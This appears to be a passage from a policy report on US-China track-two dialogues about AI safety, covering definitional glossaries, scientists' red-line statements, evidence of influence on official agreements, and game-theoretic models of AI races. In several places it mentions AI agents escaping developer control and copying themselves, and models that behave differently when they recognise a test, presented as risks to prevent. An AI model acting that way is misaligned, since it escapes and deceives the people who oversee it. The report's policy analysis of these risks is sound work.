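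The two sides differ widely over autonomous weapons. According to the Chinese entry, an unacceptable weapon is lethal, operates without any human involvement throughout its mission, cannot be stopped once activated, kills regardless of the target, and learns in ways that people cannot predict. Read literally, this covers only weapons with all five features. If the two governments agreed to ban autonomous weapons, an American negotiator would expect the ban to cover a drone that finds and attacks tanks by itself, even if its operator could call it back. A Chinese negotiator could say that China may keep the drone because someone can stop it. A ban in the Chinese sense would affect almost nothing, since few commanders would want a weapon that they couldn't stop and that killed regardless of the target.

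Both entries quote government documents that were already public, an American military directive and a paper that China submitted to UN arms talks in 2022, so a well-prepared negotiator could have found the problem without the glossary. But the experts could also ask each other about it. The state newspaper China Daily quoted Dong Ting, a Tsinghua researcher who worked on the terms, as saying in the 2025 public discussion that the exercise was about "understanding why we define things differently".

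"Loss of control" is more relevant to a warning system for AI incidents. Li Qiang, the specialist in military law who wrote the Chinese entry, found no established definition in Chinese writing and assembled one from government and technical documents. Washington and Beijing might promise to warn each other whenever a company lost control of an AI system. Both the American and Chinese definitions would cover an AI agent that escaped its developers' control and copied itself onto other computers. The Chinese definition would also cover terrorists who learned how to make a chemical weapon from a chatbot that followed their instructions, which Americans would usually call misuse. Beijing could then accuse Washington of hiding an incident that American officials didn't think they had to report.

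### Testing military AI

Another series of meetings, linked to the non-governmental organization INHR, began discussing AI around 2018 and has focused on military practice. It met in Thailand in May 2024, at about the time of the official talks in Geneva. Most of the public information about it comes from American participants interviewed for DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI*. They included Jack Shanahan, a retired general who first headed the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, and an unnamed former senior official.

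The former official said that the Chinese participants preferred to discuss broad principles, and that the Americans used exercises to show why principles were not enough. In one exercise, an algorithm's mistake caused one imaginary country's weapon to kill another country's pilot. The participants quickly saw that nobody would believe the first country's explanation. To be believed, it would have needed strict safety standards and some openness about its systems before the accident.

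After working on definitions and a voluntary code of conduct for autonomous weapons, the group therefore turned to how to test military AI. One of its proposals dealt with accidents. Neither country would let the other's investigators examine a failed weapon, so each would have to trust the other to find the cause and keep the weapon out of service until it was fixed. The Americans hoped to finish the proposed standards in Thailand and then start discussing how AI might help terrorists make chemical or biological weapons. DefenseScoop did not report whether they finished the standards or whether either military has used them.

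The conversations were not always friendly. The former official recalled a Chinese official suggesting that a 75% safety level would be enough. When the Americans objected to a 25% risk of an accident, the Chinese official asked, perhaps as a joke, whether that meant "one dead American".

### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) bring together leading scientists from China, the West and elsewhere, mainly to discuss advanced AI itself. Four scientists started them: Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua, Yoshua Bengio of Canada, and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley. The group has met five times and issues a public statement after each meeting.

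The scientists first met in October 2023 at Ditchley Park, an English country house. FAR.AI, a research organization, convened the meeting with the Ditchley Foundation and Russell's research center, according to FAR.AI's *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023). The scientists called for a joint strategy against AI's risks, and Bengio urged developers to show that their approach was safe before training or releasing a system. They were more specific in Beijing in March 2024. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) proposes limits for all AI systems, including bans on copying or improving themselves without human approval and on helping people build weapons of mass destruction. The scientists wanted governments to enforce these limits through national rules and international cooperation.

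IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, issued in Venice in September 2024, proposes that companies building frontier models demonstrate to their own government that the models will not cross the red lines. An international body would set standards for verifying that each government enforces this at home. Countries could punish violations, for example by closing their markets to violators. The statement also proposes procedures for reporting incidents. This plan is much closer to verifiable restraint than the glossaries are, because it specifies who must prove what, and to whom. It is still a proposal by scientists, and neither government has adopted it.

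The group met in Shanghai in July 2025, just before the annual World AI Conference. Concordia AI's *Special Edition*, a newsletter on the conference, reports that Chinese and foreign scientists signed a "Shanghai Consensus" calling for red lines and for research into AI that is safe by design. In London in 2026, the scientists turned to misuse. According to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026), they warned that within a year people with minimal technical skill would be able to carry out some cyberattacks that previously only states could manage. They expected biological misuse to follow soon and asked governments to coordinate their defenses. Governments may find this agenda easier to accept than limits on development, because it targets criminals and terrorists rather than either country's AI program.

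### Meetings with AI companies

In January 2024 the Financial Times revealed that staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian company Cohere had met Chinese experts in Geneva in July and October 2023. *Artificial intelligence, secret summit between US and Chinese companies*, an account in the Italian newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore, adds that governments knew of the meetings. Despite that title, the Chinese participants came from Tsinghua and state-backed institutions, and the leading AI companies ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu were absent, according to the news site DailyAI. Google DeepMind received a briefing but did not take part.

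The meetings included people from the companies that build frontier models, who would have to carry out any limits on those models. But the Western companies spoke with Chinese scholars, not with their Chinese competitors. As far as is known, the participants published no joint text, so it is hard to say what the meetings achieved. Chinese companies have since shown some interest in track two. In May 2026 a director at Alibaba's research institute joined Xiao on Tsinghua CISS's podcast *Can AI Dialogue Rebuild Trust?* (2026), where the guests discussed what industry could contribute.

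Some other channels discuss AI as one topic among several. The Asia Society takes part in a track 1.5 dialogue that began in 2023 and includes Chinese government agencies. It met for the third time in Beijing in August 2026, with AI on the agenda, according to MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026). A separate series covers "fail-safe" measures to prevent accidental or unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. After its second meeting, NTI (2026), an American organization that works to reduce nuclear dangers, reported that the participants planned a third in Beijing for about October 2026.

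### Did the experts influence the Lima statement?

R. David Edelman, a former American official in the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue, said that officials don't have time for "100-hour dialogues", so experts can explore ideas for them, and governments are then free to ignore or disown those ideas (Hass and Edelman). One of the Americans at the Thailand meeting made a stronger claim for track two, telling DefenseScoop that AI probably would not have been on the agenda at Woodside in 2023 without it. The participant said that the subject was complicated and that former officials had helped their old colleagues become comfortable enough with it to recommend it to their leaders.

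Some of that probably happened. The Americans in the Thailand group met Pentagon officials before they left and planned to meet them again afterwards. But the two presidents had other reasons to discuss AI by then. Two weeks before Woodside, both countries had signed the Bletchley Declaration at the first global AI Safety Summit, in Britain, as China-US Focus noted.

The Lima statement is the official outcome that the dialogues are most likely to have influenced. Brookings published its teams' agreement on human control of nuclear use in April 2024, seven months before Biden and Xi affirmed the principle in Lima. Kahl later said he was "proud" that the presidents had endorsed it. Andrew Forrest, the founder of the Minderoo Foundation, went further, saying this progress "came from the publication of a common glossary". His claim is hard to accept because the American glossary has no entry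 on nuclear launch decisions, and the presidents did not define "human control", the kind of term the glossaries were supposed to clarify.

The principle was also circulating well before the experts published it. The United States had adopted it as policy in 2022. In November 2023 the South China Morning Post reported that Biden and Xi were about to pledge a ban on AI in the control of nuclear weapons (cited in Breaking Defense, *Biden launches AI risk and safety talks with China*, 2023). They made no such pledge at Woodside, but soon afterwards Zhao wrote in *Underlying Challenges and Near-Term Opportunities for Engaging China* (2024) that the idea already had considerable support in Chinese policy circles.

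Officials had also been working on the question directly. GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* reports that the agreement followed months of Chinese resistance to nuclear arms talks. *China, the US and Averting Nuclear Gotterdammerung*, a commentary from the American think tank CEPA, concluded from Sullivan's briefing in Lima that the two governments had been holding deeper and more detailed talks than outsiders had guessed.

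The Brookings-Tsinghua teams had been meeting for four years by the time the idea reached the newspapers, so they may have helped it gain support in Beijing. Or the experts may have agreed on the idea easily because both governments were already inclined to accept it. The public record fits either explanation. A Chinese negotiator's account, or a draft that the experts passed to officials, could show which is right, but nothing like that seems to be public. At most, the evidence shows that the dialogue tested an idea that officials later adopted.

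Experts may have more to contribute to the details the presidents left out. Zhao argued in early 2024 that if China's leaders endorsed a broad principle, its officials and experts would have more freedom to discuss specific rules. Sun Chenghao of CISS has since proposed breaking nuclear systems down into their separate steps, identifying the risks of using AI in each, and looking for red lines that both countries could accept. He considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic. He also proposes extending the principle to other strategic weapons, and says track-two talks could begin to define which ones. Xiao and colleagues published these ideas in June 2026, but the governments have not announced any definitions.

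### Other claims of influence

Zhang Ya-Qin has said that many governments, including China's, used the IDAIS statements in forming their policies, according to *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks*. He is a founder of IDAIS, so he is not a neutral judge, and he did not name a policy. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, also credits the Ditchley and Beijing statements with informing later official negotiations.

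At least one Chinese text resembles the scientists' proposals. China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which Li quotes in the entry on loss of control, warns that future AI might copy itself, acquire resources on its own and seek power. The Beijing statement had asked governments to prevent several of the same things. But AI researchers had been writing about those dangers for years, so the framework's warning could have come from many sources.

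The same problem arises with incident warnings. Shortly before Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, Xiao called for the two countries to communicate better about major AI incidents, and in September Bessent announced Washington's notification proposal. The proposals are similar, but the idea was already familiar. In 2024, China-US Focus had discussed a hotline for AI incidents and doubted that it would help much, because earlier crisis lines between the two countries had worked poorly.

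## Why have the unofficial dialogues had limited effect?

American and Chinese experts have agreed on many of the dangers of AI, but their governments have acted on few of the experts' proposals. The main reason is probably political, because leaders decide when the two countries cooperate. Participants and analysts also blame the mix of people at the meetings, weak links to officials, and vague statements. These complaints are partly right, but even better-run dialogues would need governments that wanted a result.

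### How to tell whether a dialogue worked

An unofficial dialogue can have an effect in several ways. A government may adopt an idea that experts proposed there. Participants may change their minds about the other country and influence colleagues at home. People who met at a dialogue may be able to reach each other in a crisis after official contact has broken down.

When governments adopt an idea, the public record seldom shows where it came from. Jack Shanahan, the retired general in the Thailand dialogue, said that "years of quiet dialogue" between experts had made the Lima statement on nuclear weapons possible, according to NPR's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (2026). No public evidence confirms this or similar claims by other participants.

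Stronger evidence comes from Sarah Beran, the top China official on Biden's National Security Council. China cut off military talks in 2022, after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan. Beran told NPR that American officials then used track-two meetings to float ideas about who might attend renewed talks and what they might discuss. The officials took those ideas back into formal channels, and Biden and Xi agreed at their Woodside summit to resume the talks. The Wire China (2024) similarly reports that a week before the summit, Pentagon and White House officials asked retired American officers visiting Beijing to probe China's readiness. In both cases, the government already knew what it wanted to find out, and the experts helped it test an idea, which is easier than persuading it to accept a new one.

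Changed beliefs are harder to observe. In *Talking to the Enemy*, Dalia Dassa Kaye examined whether dialogues in the Middle East and South Asia had led participants to think about security more cooperatively, and whether their ideas had reached official policy. She concluded that the main result in the Middle East was a network of influential people who were more open to cooperation. But people who agree to attend such meetings may be more open to begin with, and confidentiality makes this difficult to check. According to Global Brief's *The Future of Track Two Diplomacy* (2015), organizers keep much of the discussion confidential by design, and it usually has influence through ideas and people that move into government. Samm Sacks, an expert on Chinese technology who attended several AI dialogues in China in the summer of 2026, told NPR that people speak more candidly when they don't have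 to reach a public consensus.

Unofficial contact as a whole declined as relations worsened and the pandemic stopped travel, according to The Star's *Unofficial US-China dialogue* (2022). The Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue continued through both. Outsiders can see whether a dialogue keeps meeting, but its value in a crisis would depend on whether somebody used it to pass a message that officials believed, and both governments would probably keep that secret.

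The statistical evidence is also inconclusive. *Theories of Change for Track II Diplomacy*, a report by Founders Pledge, a charity adviser that has supported several of these dialogues, cites research by Tobias Böhmelt on conflict mediation. He found that official mediation was about 1.2 times as effective when unofficial talks accompanied it. Founders Pledge itself calls this weak evidence. Organizers may start unofficial talks mainly where a settlement already looks likely, which would produce the same correlation even if the talks had no effect.

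### Who takes part

Participants in unofficial dialogues cannot commit their governments. That limits even the dialogues that historians consider successful, so it cannot by itself explain disappointing results. Whether governments pay attention matters more. Scott Kennedy, who takes part in an economic dialogue run by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, told NPR that such talks need some support from both governments. He said they can gain time and prepare for official contact but cannot fill a "vacuum" of leadership.

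A more specific complaint is that the wrong experts attend. Xu and Sun, in *The U.S.-China AI Dialogue Would Benefit From More Stakeholders*, wrote after the Geneva talks that most participants in AI dialogues were foreign policy and military professionals, with few scientists or company staff. They argued that this kept the discussion on geopolitics rather than technical problems. Their description fits the Brookings-Tsinghua teams better than the AI scientists' own series, the International Dialogues on AI Safety. Yet neither government has adopted the plan that those scientists issued in Venice. Company staff have also joined some talks. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *Consensus Agreement* (2025) records the eighth round of a dialogue on the digital economy, in which industry experts helped write recommendations on subjects including AI and semiconductors. More technical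 expertise may therefore improve proposals without making governments more likely to accept them.

Companies and governments also have reasons to keep well-informed people away from the dialogues. Guest and Williams (2024) explain in *Topics for track IIs* that an AI developer may fear that its employees will reveal what it has achieved internally, while a government may fear that a rival will learn its country's strengths and weaknesses. Safety knowledge can also be sensitive. For example, developers use people's ratings of a model's answers to train it to behave better, but the same training makes the model more useful. An American engineer who explained how to do this well could help a Chinese company improve its product.

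Chinese executives also face a political constraint. Few have dared to contradict national policy since the government's crackdown on technology companies in 2021 and 2022, according to Project Syndicate's *Managing the Sino-American AI Race*. An executive could bring technical knowledge to a dialogue but might not be free to offer an independent opinion.

Chinese participants tend to be closer to the state than American ones. Global Times' *Third China-US Track 1.5 Dialogue held in Beijing* (2026) lists government departments, local governments and think tanks on the Chinese side, and organizations such as the Asia Society on the American side. *AI Safety in China #19* reports that China's network of AI safety institutes includes state-backed laboratories and government-affiliated think tanks. Founders Pledge found that Chinese participants often read prepared statements in formal sessions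 and spoke more freely over coffee or drinks.

The Chinese participants' close ties to the state make it hard for an American to tell whether a Chinese colleague is giving a personal judgment or an official message. But those ties should also make it easier for ideas to reach Beijing. An American proposal may reach a ministry soon after the meeting, whereas a Chinese proposal may go no further than a Washington think tank. The difference between the delegations could therefore help explain why the dialogues have had little effect in Washington, but it is a poor explanation for their limited effect in Beijing.

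### How experts reach officials

Yaqi Li argues in *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (China Focus, 2026) that in Washington, the experts who attend dialogues and the staff who write AI policy "operate in largely separate professional worlds". Foundations concerned about AI safety fund much of the dialogue work, while think tanks that focus on competition with China have more influence on Congress and the White House. Li's example is that no procedure exists for passing the definitions in the American half of the Brookings-Tsinghua glossary to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency that develops technical standards.

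Li does not measure how often the two groups meet, and some participants, such as Kahl and members of the Thailand group, have had good contacts in the Pentagon, but those were with the Biden administration. Founders Pledge noticed a slight liberal bias in some dialogues, which would reduce their access when Republicans govern. The language of the dialogues may also have become a handicap. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) notes that the second Trump administration avoided the word "safety", and quotes Vice President JD Vance's dismissal of "hand-wringing" about it. The separation Li describes is probably real, but it seems to vary with changes of government.

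### Politics and vague promises

Disagreement about AI does not seem to be the main obstacle. Siddiqui and colleagues compared 44 government and company documents from the two countries in their original languages and found at least moderate overlap on every major category of risk they tracked except privacy. They collected the documents in April 2024, so the sample includes a Biden order that Trump has since revoked, and it contains about twice as many Chinese documents as American ones. Still, it shows considerable agreement on paper a month before the Geneva talks, which nonetheless produced no joint text.

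Political events have ended many better-established exchanges. Jay Kimmel, a former US diplomat who now works on AI safety, points out that China also suspended talks on law enforcement and climate change after Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, although these talks had nothing to do with the island. Earlier crises, such as the American bombing of China's embassy in Belgrade, caused similar breaks. RAND, an American research organization, reviewed track 1.5 and track 2 dialogues and concluded that rivalry and mistrust between the two countries were stifling the dialogues' impact.

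According to Project Syndicate, China's leaders treated the Geneva meeting as mainly about relations with the United States and only secondarily about AI. They consider such talks too important to leave to technical experts. American politics has mattered just as much. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI. The experts kept meeting, but no official AI dialogue resumed until Trump and Xi endorsed one in May 2026. The timing suggests that leaders' decisions determine when official progress happens, although the experts may have made it easier.

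Critics also say that expert statements are too general to carry out. Kimmel cites as a warning a 2015 agreement in which the two governments promised not to support the cyber theft of trade secrets if the intent was to give companies a competitive advantage. Neither trusted the other to judge intent, and the agreement soon failed. Terms that sound technical can also be ambiguous. When Xi called in July 2026 for "secure and controllable" AI, he could have meant AI that is safe for its users or AI that does not depend on foreign technology.

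Vagueness does not seem to prevent governments from adopting an idea. Two presidents endorsed the vague Lima statement, while no government took up the far more specific Venice plan. Because a general statement requires less, it is easier to accept but also changes less. China-US Focus therefore recommends that unofficial talks on military AI concentrate on practice. Project Syndicate gives the example of autonomous weapons. A president will not approve every use of a drone, so each country's armed forces would need detailed rules to carry out an agreement, and experts could work on those rules.

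### Kimmel's survey

In a survey published by the newsletter ChinaTalk in September 2026, Kimmel compared the hopes of track-two participants with the experience of negotiators. The respondents were seven former US officials who had taken part in official dialogues with China under Obama, Trump or Biden, and six people involved in track-two or AI safety work. They rated twelve possible topics for a government dialogue on AI, some taken from the study by Siddiqui and colleagues.

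Each person scored every topic from 1 to 5 on feasibility and on value. Feasibility meant the chance that a government dialogue could make meaningful progress on the topic, given the many ways talks with China fail. Value meant the topic's importance for reducing serious risks from advanced AI.

Both groups broadly agreed that cooperation would be valuable, though the track-two group considered the topics more urgent. They differed more on what governments could achieve. The track-two group was more optimistic about nearly every topic, while the former officials rated only two above 50% for feasibility. One was nuclear risk, on which the two countries already had the Lima statement. The other was using new AI models to find and fix security holes in open-source software, which companies in both countries use.

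When Kimmel combined feasibility and value, four topics led:

- the risk that current or near-future models could help people make chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons
- controls on models to prevent biological misuse
- risks from non-state actors, such as terrorists
- renewed discussion of nuclear risk

The first three overlap heavily, since a terrorist with a biological weapon would fall under all of them. Kimmel thinks they did well because experts can discuss them in technical terms and both governments want to prevent them. Software security did not make the list, although the former officials gave it a high feasibility score. Kimmel says it might benefit from a statement of principles but would require close cooperation.

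Thirteen people's answers are very limited evidence of what negotiators or AI experts in general believe. If one of the seven former officials had changed a score from 2 to 4, the group's average would have moved by almost 0.3 points. Kimmel found the former officials through professional contacts and the others through contacts and referrals, so the answers may reflect one circle of acquaintances. All seven former officials were American, but feasibility depends equally on Beijing.

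The gap in optimism has several possible explanations. Former negotiators may be realistic because they have watched talks fail, or too pessimistic because AI creates dangers that earlier talks did not cover. People who spend their time on track-two dialogues presumably think dialogue can work. The survey can't show which group is right because it recorded expectations, not results.

Some unofficial dialogues may have had limited effect because they concentrate on AI escaping human control, possibly one of the hardest subjects for Beijing to take up. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), written after the World AI Conference in Shanghai, judged that proposals on this risk were unlikely to gain support in China. It saw better prospects for proposals to stop people from misusing AI for cyber, biological or chemical attacks. However, Shanahan told NPR that he had begun to see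 more willingness among Chinese participants to discuss AI's risks, even while China considers itself behind.

### The defense of deniable talks

Edelman, of the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue, accepts that unofficial experts have less access than diplomats. But in his podcast with Hass, he argues that their distance from government is useful because it gives governments "total deniability". If an American official proposed a limit on AI training, Beijing would look for a hidden advantage, and opponents in Washington might attack the idea before anyone had studied it. A professor could propose the same limit, and both governments could watch the reaction and disown the proposal. Edelman compares this with a UN group of cybersecurity experts whose conclusions governments could accept in part or reject.

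Brookings adds, in its summary of the podcast, that participants in the dialogue have been able to explore issues before governments had fully developed their positions. This helps because officials have to defend a policy once their government has announced it. Kimmel wrote in September 2026 that both governments were still in the early stages of developing positions on AI safety, so experts may still have this advantage on some questions.

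Beran's account of the military talks shows that the method can work. But because governments can disown the ideas raised in unofficial dialogues, they can also ignore them without consequence, and outsiders can't trace the ideas that succeed. Ryan Hass adds that progress is "jagged", with unproductive meetings followed by sudden advances. He may be right, but one could excuse almost any period without results this way.

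A simpler defense of the dialogues is based on their cost. Founders Pledge estimates that a session usually costs between $100,000 and $300,000. Since a misunderstanding between two nuclear powers could be catastrophic, even a small chance of preventing one might justify the expense. This argument does not require proof that the experts influenced any particular agreement, though Founders Pledge has an interest in its conclusion because it made or advised on a grant to the Brookings dialogue.

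### The Pugwash conferences

Defenders of track two dialogues often cite the Pugwash conferences, where American, Soviet and other scientists began discussing nuclear weapons in 1957. The conferences helped in negotiations over a nuclear test ban. The United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on how to distinguish a secret underground explosion from an earthquake. The United States wanted to send inspectors, but the Soviet Union objected. Pugwash participants suggested using unmanned seismic detectors, known as "black boxes". According to Founders Pledge, two senior American officials thought the conferences had produced a breakthrough: Glenn Seaborg, who ran the Atomic Energy Commission, and Jerome Wiesner, who advised President Kennedy on science.

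The governments signed a test ban in 1963, six years after the first conference, but did not use the black boxes. The treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It left underground tests legal, which avoided the verification problem that the black boxes were meant to solve. The scientists' proposal had still helped to move the talks forward.

Their influence on missile defense took longer. American scientists feared that such defenses would lead the other side to build more missiles and would tempt both sides to strike first in a crisis. The head of the Soviet Pugwash delegation was skeptical in January 1964 but became more sympathetic later that year, after further informal meetings with Americans. Soviet scientists had connections to the political leadership, and in 1972, 15 years after the first conference, the two governments signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty,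 which strictly limited missile defenses.

Matthew Evangelista, a political scientist whose history of these contacts Founders Pledge draws on, argues that Soviet centralization sometimes helped because once the general secretary supported an idea, he could overcome resistance from the military and its industries. Xi is also a powerful general secretary, but that alone does not show that scientists could persuade him. Even in the Soviet case, little evidence survives of what the scientists told their leaders. Those leaders also wanted an arms agreement and may have doubted that missile defenses would work.

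The Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue began only in 2019, so it is not unusually slow by the standard of Pugwash. But AI companies replace their leading models within months, so an agreement that took 15 years could come long after the systems it was meant to govern. Pugwash also gave American and Soviet scientists contact they could hardly get elsewhere. Today Concordia AI counts 12 unofficial AI dialogues between China and the West, according to Kimmel, so another meeting probably adds less than a Pugwash meeting did. Cold War governments also controlled their own missiles, whereas private companies build most frontier AI, so persuading a president would be only part of the work.

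### Proposed reforms

Several proposals aim to connect experts with officials. Li, for example, wants people from the dialogues to act as liaisons to NIST and to its Chinese counterpart, the standards committee TC260. This would let technical work inform policy without a diplomatic agreement. Liaisons alone would not produce common standards, because the two bodies' glossaries differ.

Li also wants the American participants to brief Congress regularly, and describes what they learn as "intelligence, not concession". After the January 2023 round of a U.S.-China economic dialogue, participants from both countries wrote notes with policy suggestions, which went to both governments, according to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Economic Dialogue*. If AI dialogues followed this model and released the notes some years later, historians could compare them with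 official decisions. That would make the dialogues' influence easier to measure while protecting candid discussion at the time.

Li also proposes that governments hire people from the dialogues. Jade Leung, for example, moved from research on AI governance to the post of chief technology officer at Britain's AI Safety Institute. Hiring would bring in knowledge that officials lack, but it requires political protection, as the abrupt removal of CAISI's head in April 2026 showed.

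Xu and Sun suggest bringing in more scientists and companies through joint research on subjects such as deepfakes and algorithmic bias. Guest and Williams address the fear of leaks by identifying safer topics. Companies could compare lessons from outside audits or discuss how to detect abnormal model behavior, without explaining how to build a stronger model. According to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment proposes exchanges on how to test models that behave differently when they recognize a test. Work on these subjects would also produce more specific results than another statement of principles.

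Founders Pledge recommends including more right-leaning Americans so that a dialogue keeps some access when the government changes. It also recommends funding the same participants for several years so that they can build trust. Li asks Chinese institutions to publish their research methods and accept outside review. That would help foreigners judge whether a finding is independent, though institutions close to the state may not be free to agree.

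Kimmel proposes steps that the governments themselves could take. Washington could invite public comments before AI talks, as it did for a new US-China trade board, and officials could join track-two meetings on the margins to explain what they need to know. The governments could then start a working group on one or two topics, beginning with simple information sharing. Kyle Chan of Brookings argues that official talks also matter because they give Chinese participants a "green light from the top". A regular government dialogue would give experts a schedule to work to and officials a reason to ask for their advice, neither of which the Brookings and Tsinghua teams had for most of their first seven years.

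## Would both countries gain from sharing information about AI?

Most proposals for exchanges between the United States and China assume that both countries would benefit. Both probably would gain from sharing methods that make AI safer and from agreeing on procedures for handling it. They are less certain to gain from sharing information about how capable their AI is, because this could lead a rival to relax or to take more risks. Two mathematical models of technology races help explain when to expect each response.

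### Five kinds of information

Guest and Williams name two ways an exchange can leak information. "Proliferation" spreads knowledge of how to build AI with more offensive or military uses, and "unintended capabilities disclosure" reveals what a country's AI can already do.

| Information | Example | Who gains | What could leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety methods | A way to stop an AI system from copying itself | Both, if an accident in one country could harm the other | Techniques that also make AI more useful |
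| Test results | A model can help an amateur make a virus | Mainly the country that could not run the test | The model's abilities, and how testers brought them out |
| Incidents | An AI agent has escaped and is attacking foreign networks | Both: one can defend itself, the other avoids blame | Weaknesses in the sender's systems |
| Capabilities | The scores of an unreleased model | Depends on how close the two countries are | The size of the lead |
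| Plans | The date and size of a future training run | The receiver, if it can believe them | Targets for spies, or a reason to speed up |

A country can gain by sharing a safety method with a rival. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) gives the example of a technique that reliably keeps an AI system from copying or improving itself without human approval. A system that escaped in China could do damage in the United States, so Americans would be safer if a Chinese company used a technique developed in the United States.

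Sharing test results would benefit the two countries less evenly. Because most leading Chinese models are open-weight and most American ones are closed, China would usually learn more from American results than the United States would from Chinese ones. The most important results are also the most sensitive. To estimate how much damage AI-assisted hackers could do to a country's networks, researchers may need detailed knowledge of those networks, which a rival could use to attack them. Testing how often a model makes false statements doesn't require such sensitive knowledge.

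An incident warning can reveal less, because the sender has to report what is happening but not how the system works. Plans are harder to share usefully, because a government can easily invent them and change them the next day. Its rival would learn little without a way to check them.

A country that is behind may also prefer to withhold information until it has caught up. In ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, the former diplomat Jay Kimmel writes that China now seems to be racing for nuclear parity rather than negotiating controls "from 'behind'", which he sees as the stronger parallel to AI. If he is right, Beijing would be least willing to reveal its AI capabilities when it is most convinced that it is losing.

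### A race between two teams

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, used a simple model to show that openness can make a race more dangerous. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, *µ*. It then chooses a safety level, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster, so a safety level of 0.7 leaves a 30% chance of disaster.

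A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival's AI works, the payoff is 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0, a team doesn't care who succeeds, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The researchers look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could gain by changing only its own.

Suppose that two teams have full enmity (*e* = 1), that *µ* = 1, and that both teams know both capabilities. The leader's capability is 0.8 and the laggard's is 0.6. If the leader wins, the laggard gets nothing, whether or not the leader's AI works. The laggard therefore loses nothing by dropping almost all its precautions, which raises its score to nearly 0.6. The leader must keep its own score at about 0.6 to stay ahead, which limits its safety level to its lead of 0.2, so the chance of disaster is 0.8. If the capabilities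 were 0.9 and 0.3, the leader could maintain a safety level of 0.6, and the chance of disaster would be 0.4.

When enmity is lower, the leader can be safer with the same lead, because the laggard then has something to lose from a disaster. The leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the level of enmity, *e*, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.2, lowering *e* from 1 to 0.5 raises the safety level from 0.2 to 0.4 and reduces the chance of disaster from 0.8 to 0.6.

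Suppose neither team knows any capability, even its own. Both choose the same safety level, and each has an even chance of winning. If one team lowered its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning would rise by about 0.01, but the risk of disaster would rise by 0.01 in the half of cases where it would have won anyway. With full enmity, the gain and the loss balance at a safety level of 0.5. The chance of disaster is then 0.5, however large the lead is.

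Governments usually fall between these extremes, since they know more about their own AI than about a rival's. In that case, each team in the two-team example chooses a safety level equal to half its capability. The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster:

| Capabilities | Neither team knows anything | Each knows only its own | Both know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
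| 0.9 and 0.3 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| Average over all pairs | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

Knowing the rival's capability makes a close race more dangerous and a lopsided one safer. Full knowledge is safer than complete ignorance only if the lead is above 0.5, which happens in a quarter of random pairs. But governments already know about their own AI, so their choice is whether to share that knowledge. Sharing would move them from the third column of the table to the fourth, which leaves the average risk unchanged in this example.

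Disclosure does change the average risk when capability matters more relative to cutting corners (a higher *µ*). At *µ* = 3, the average risk is about 0.15 if each team knows only its own capability and 0.30 if both teams know both capabilities. When capabilities are private, only a weak team cuts corners, and it wins only if its rival is also weak. When they are public, two strong teams also cut corners if they are nearly level. Disclosure can instead reduce the average risk when enmity (*e*) and *µ* are both low. At *e* = 0.5 and *µ* = 0.4, the risk falls from 0.82 to 0.73.

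Armstrong and colleagues conclude that teams should share more when enmity is low and capability matters little, and otherwise consider keeping what they know private. They also warn that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust teams would need for any agreement to slow down.

### A race in which the weaker side can win

The team with the higher score always wins in *Racing to the Precipice*, so even a tiny lead is worth a great deal. Real research involves luck. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, therefore gave the weaker side a chance. They model two states that compete to build a dangerous military technology. A state's performance is again its capability minus its safety level, but its chance of winning now rises gradually with its lead in performance:

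chance of winning = 1 / (1 + exp(−*m* × lead))

The number *m* measures how decisive a performance lead is. At *m* = 0, each side has a 50% chance of winning regardless of performance. A performance lead of 0.2 gives a 55% chance of winning at *m* = 1, 73% at *m* = 5 and 88% at *m* = 10. As *m* grows without limit, the model approaches the one by Armstrong and colleagues.

More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a state gains more by cutting corners on safety. Decisiveness also determines whether disclosure helps. Two states that learn they are far apart will compete less, while two that learn they are nearly level will give up safety to get ahead. In an example with enmity at 0.9 and *µ* at 1.44, disclosure lowers the risk when decisiveness, *m*, is below about 6 and raises it when *m* is higher. At *m* = 6, a performance lead of 0.2 wins 77% of the time.

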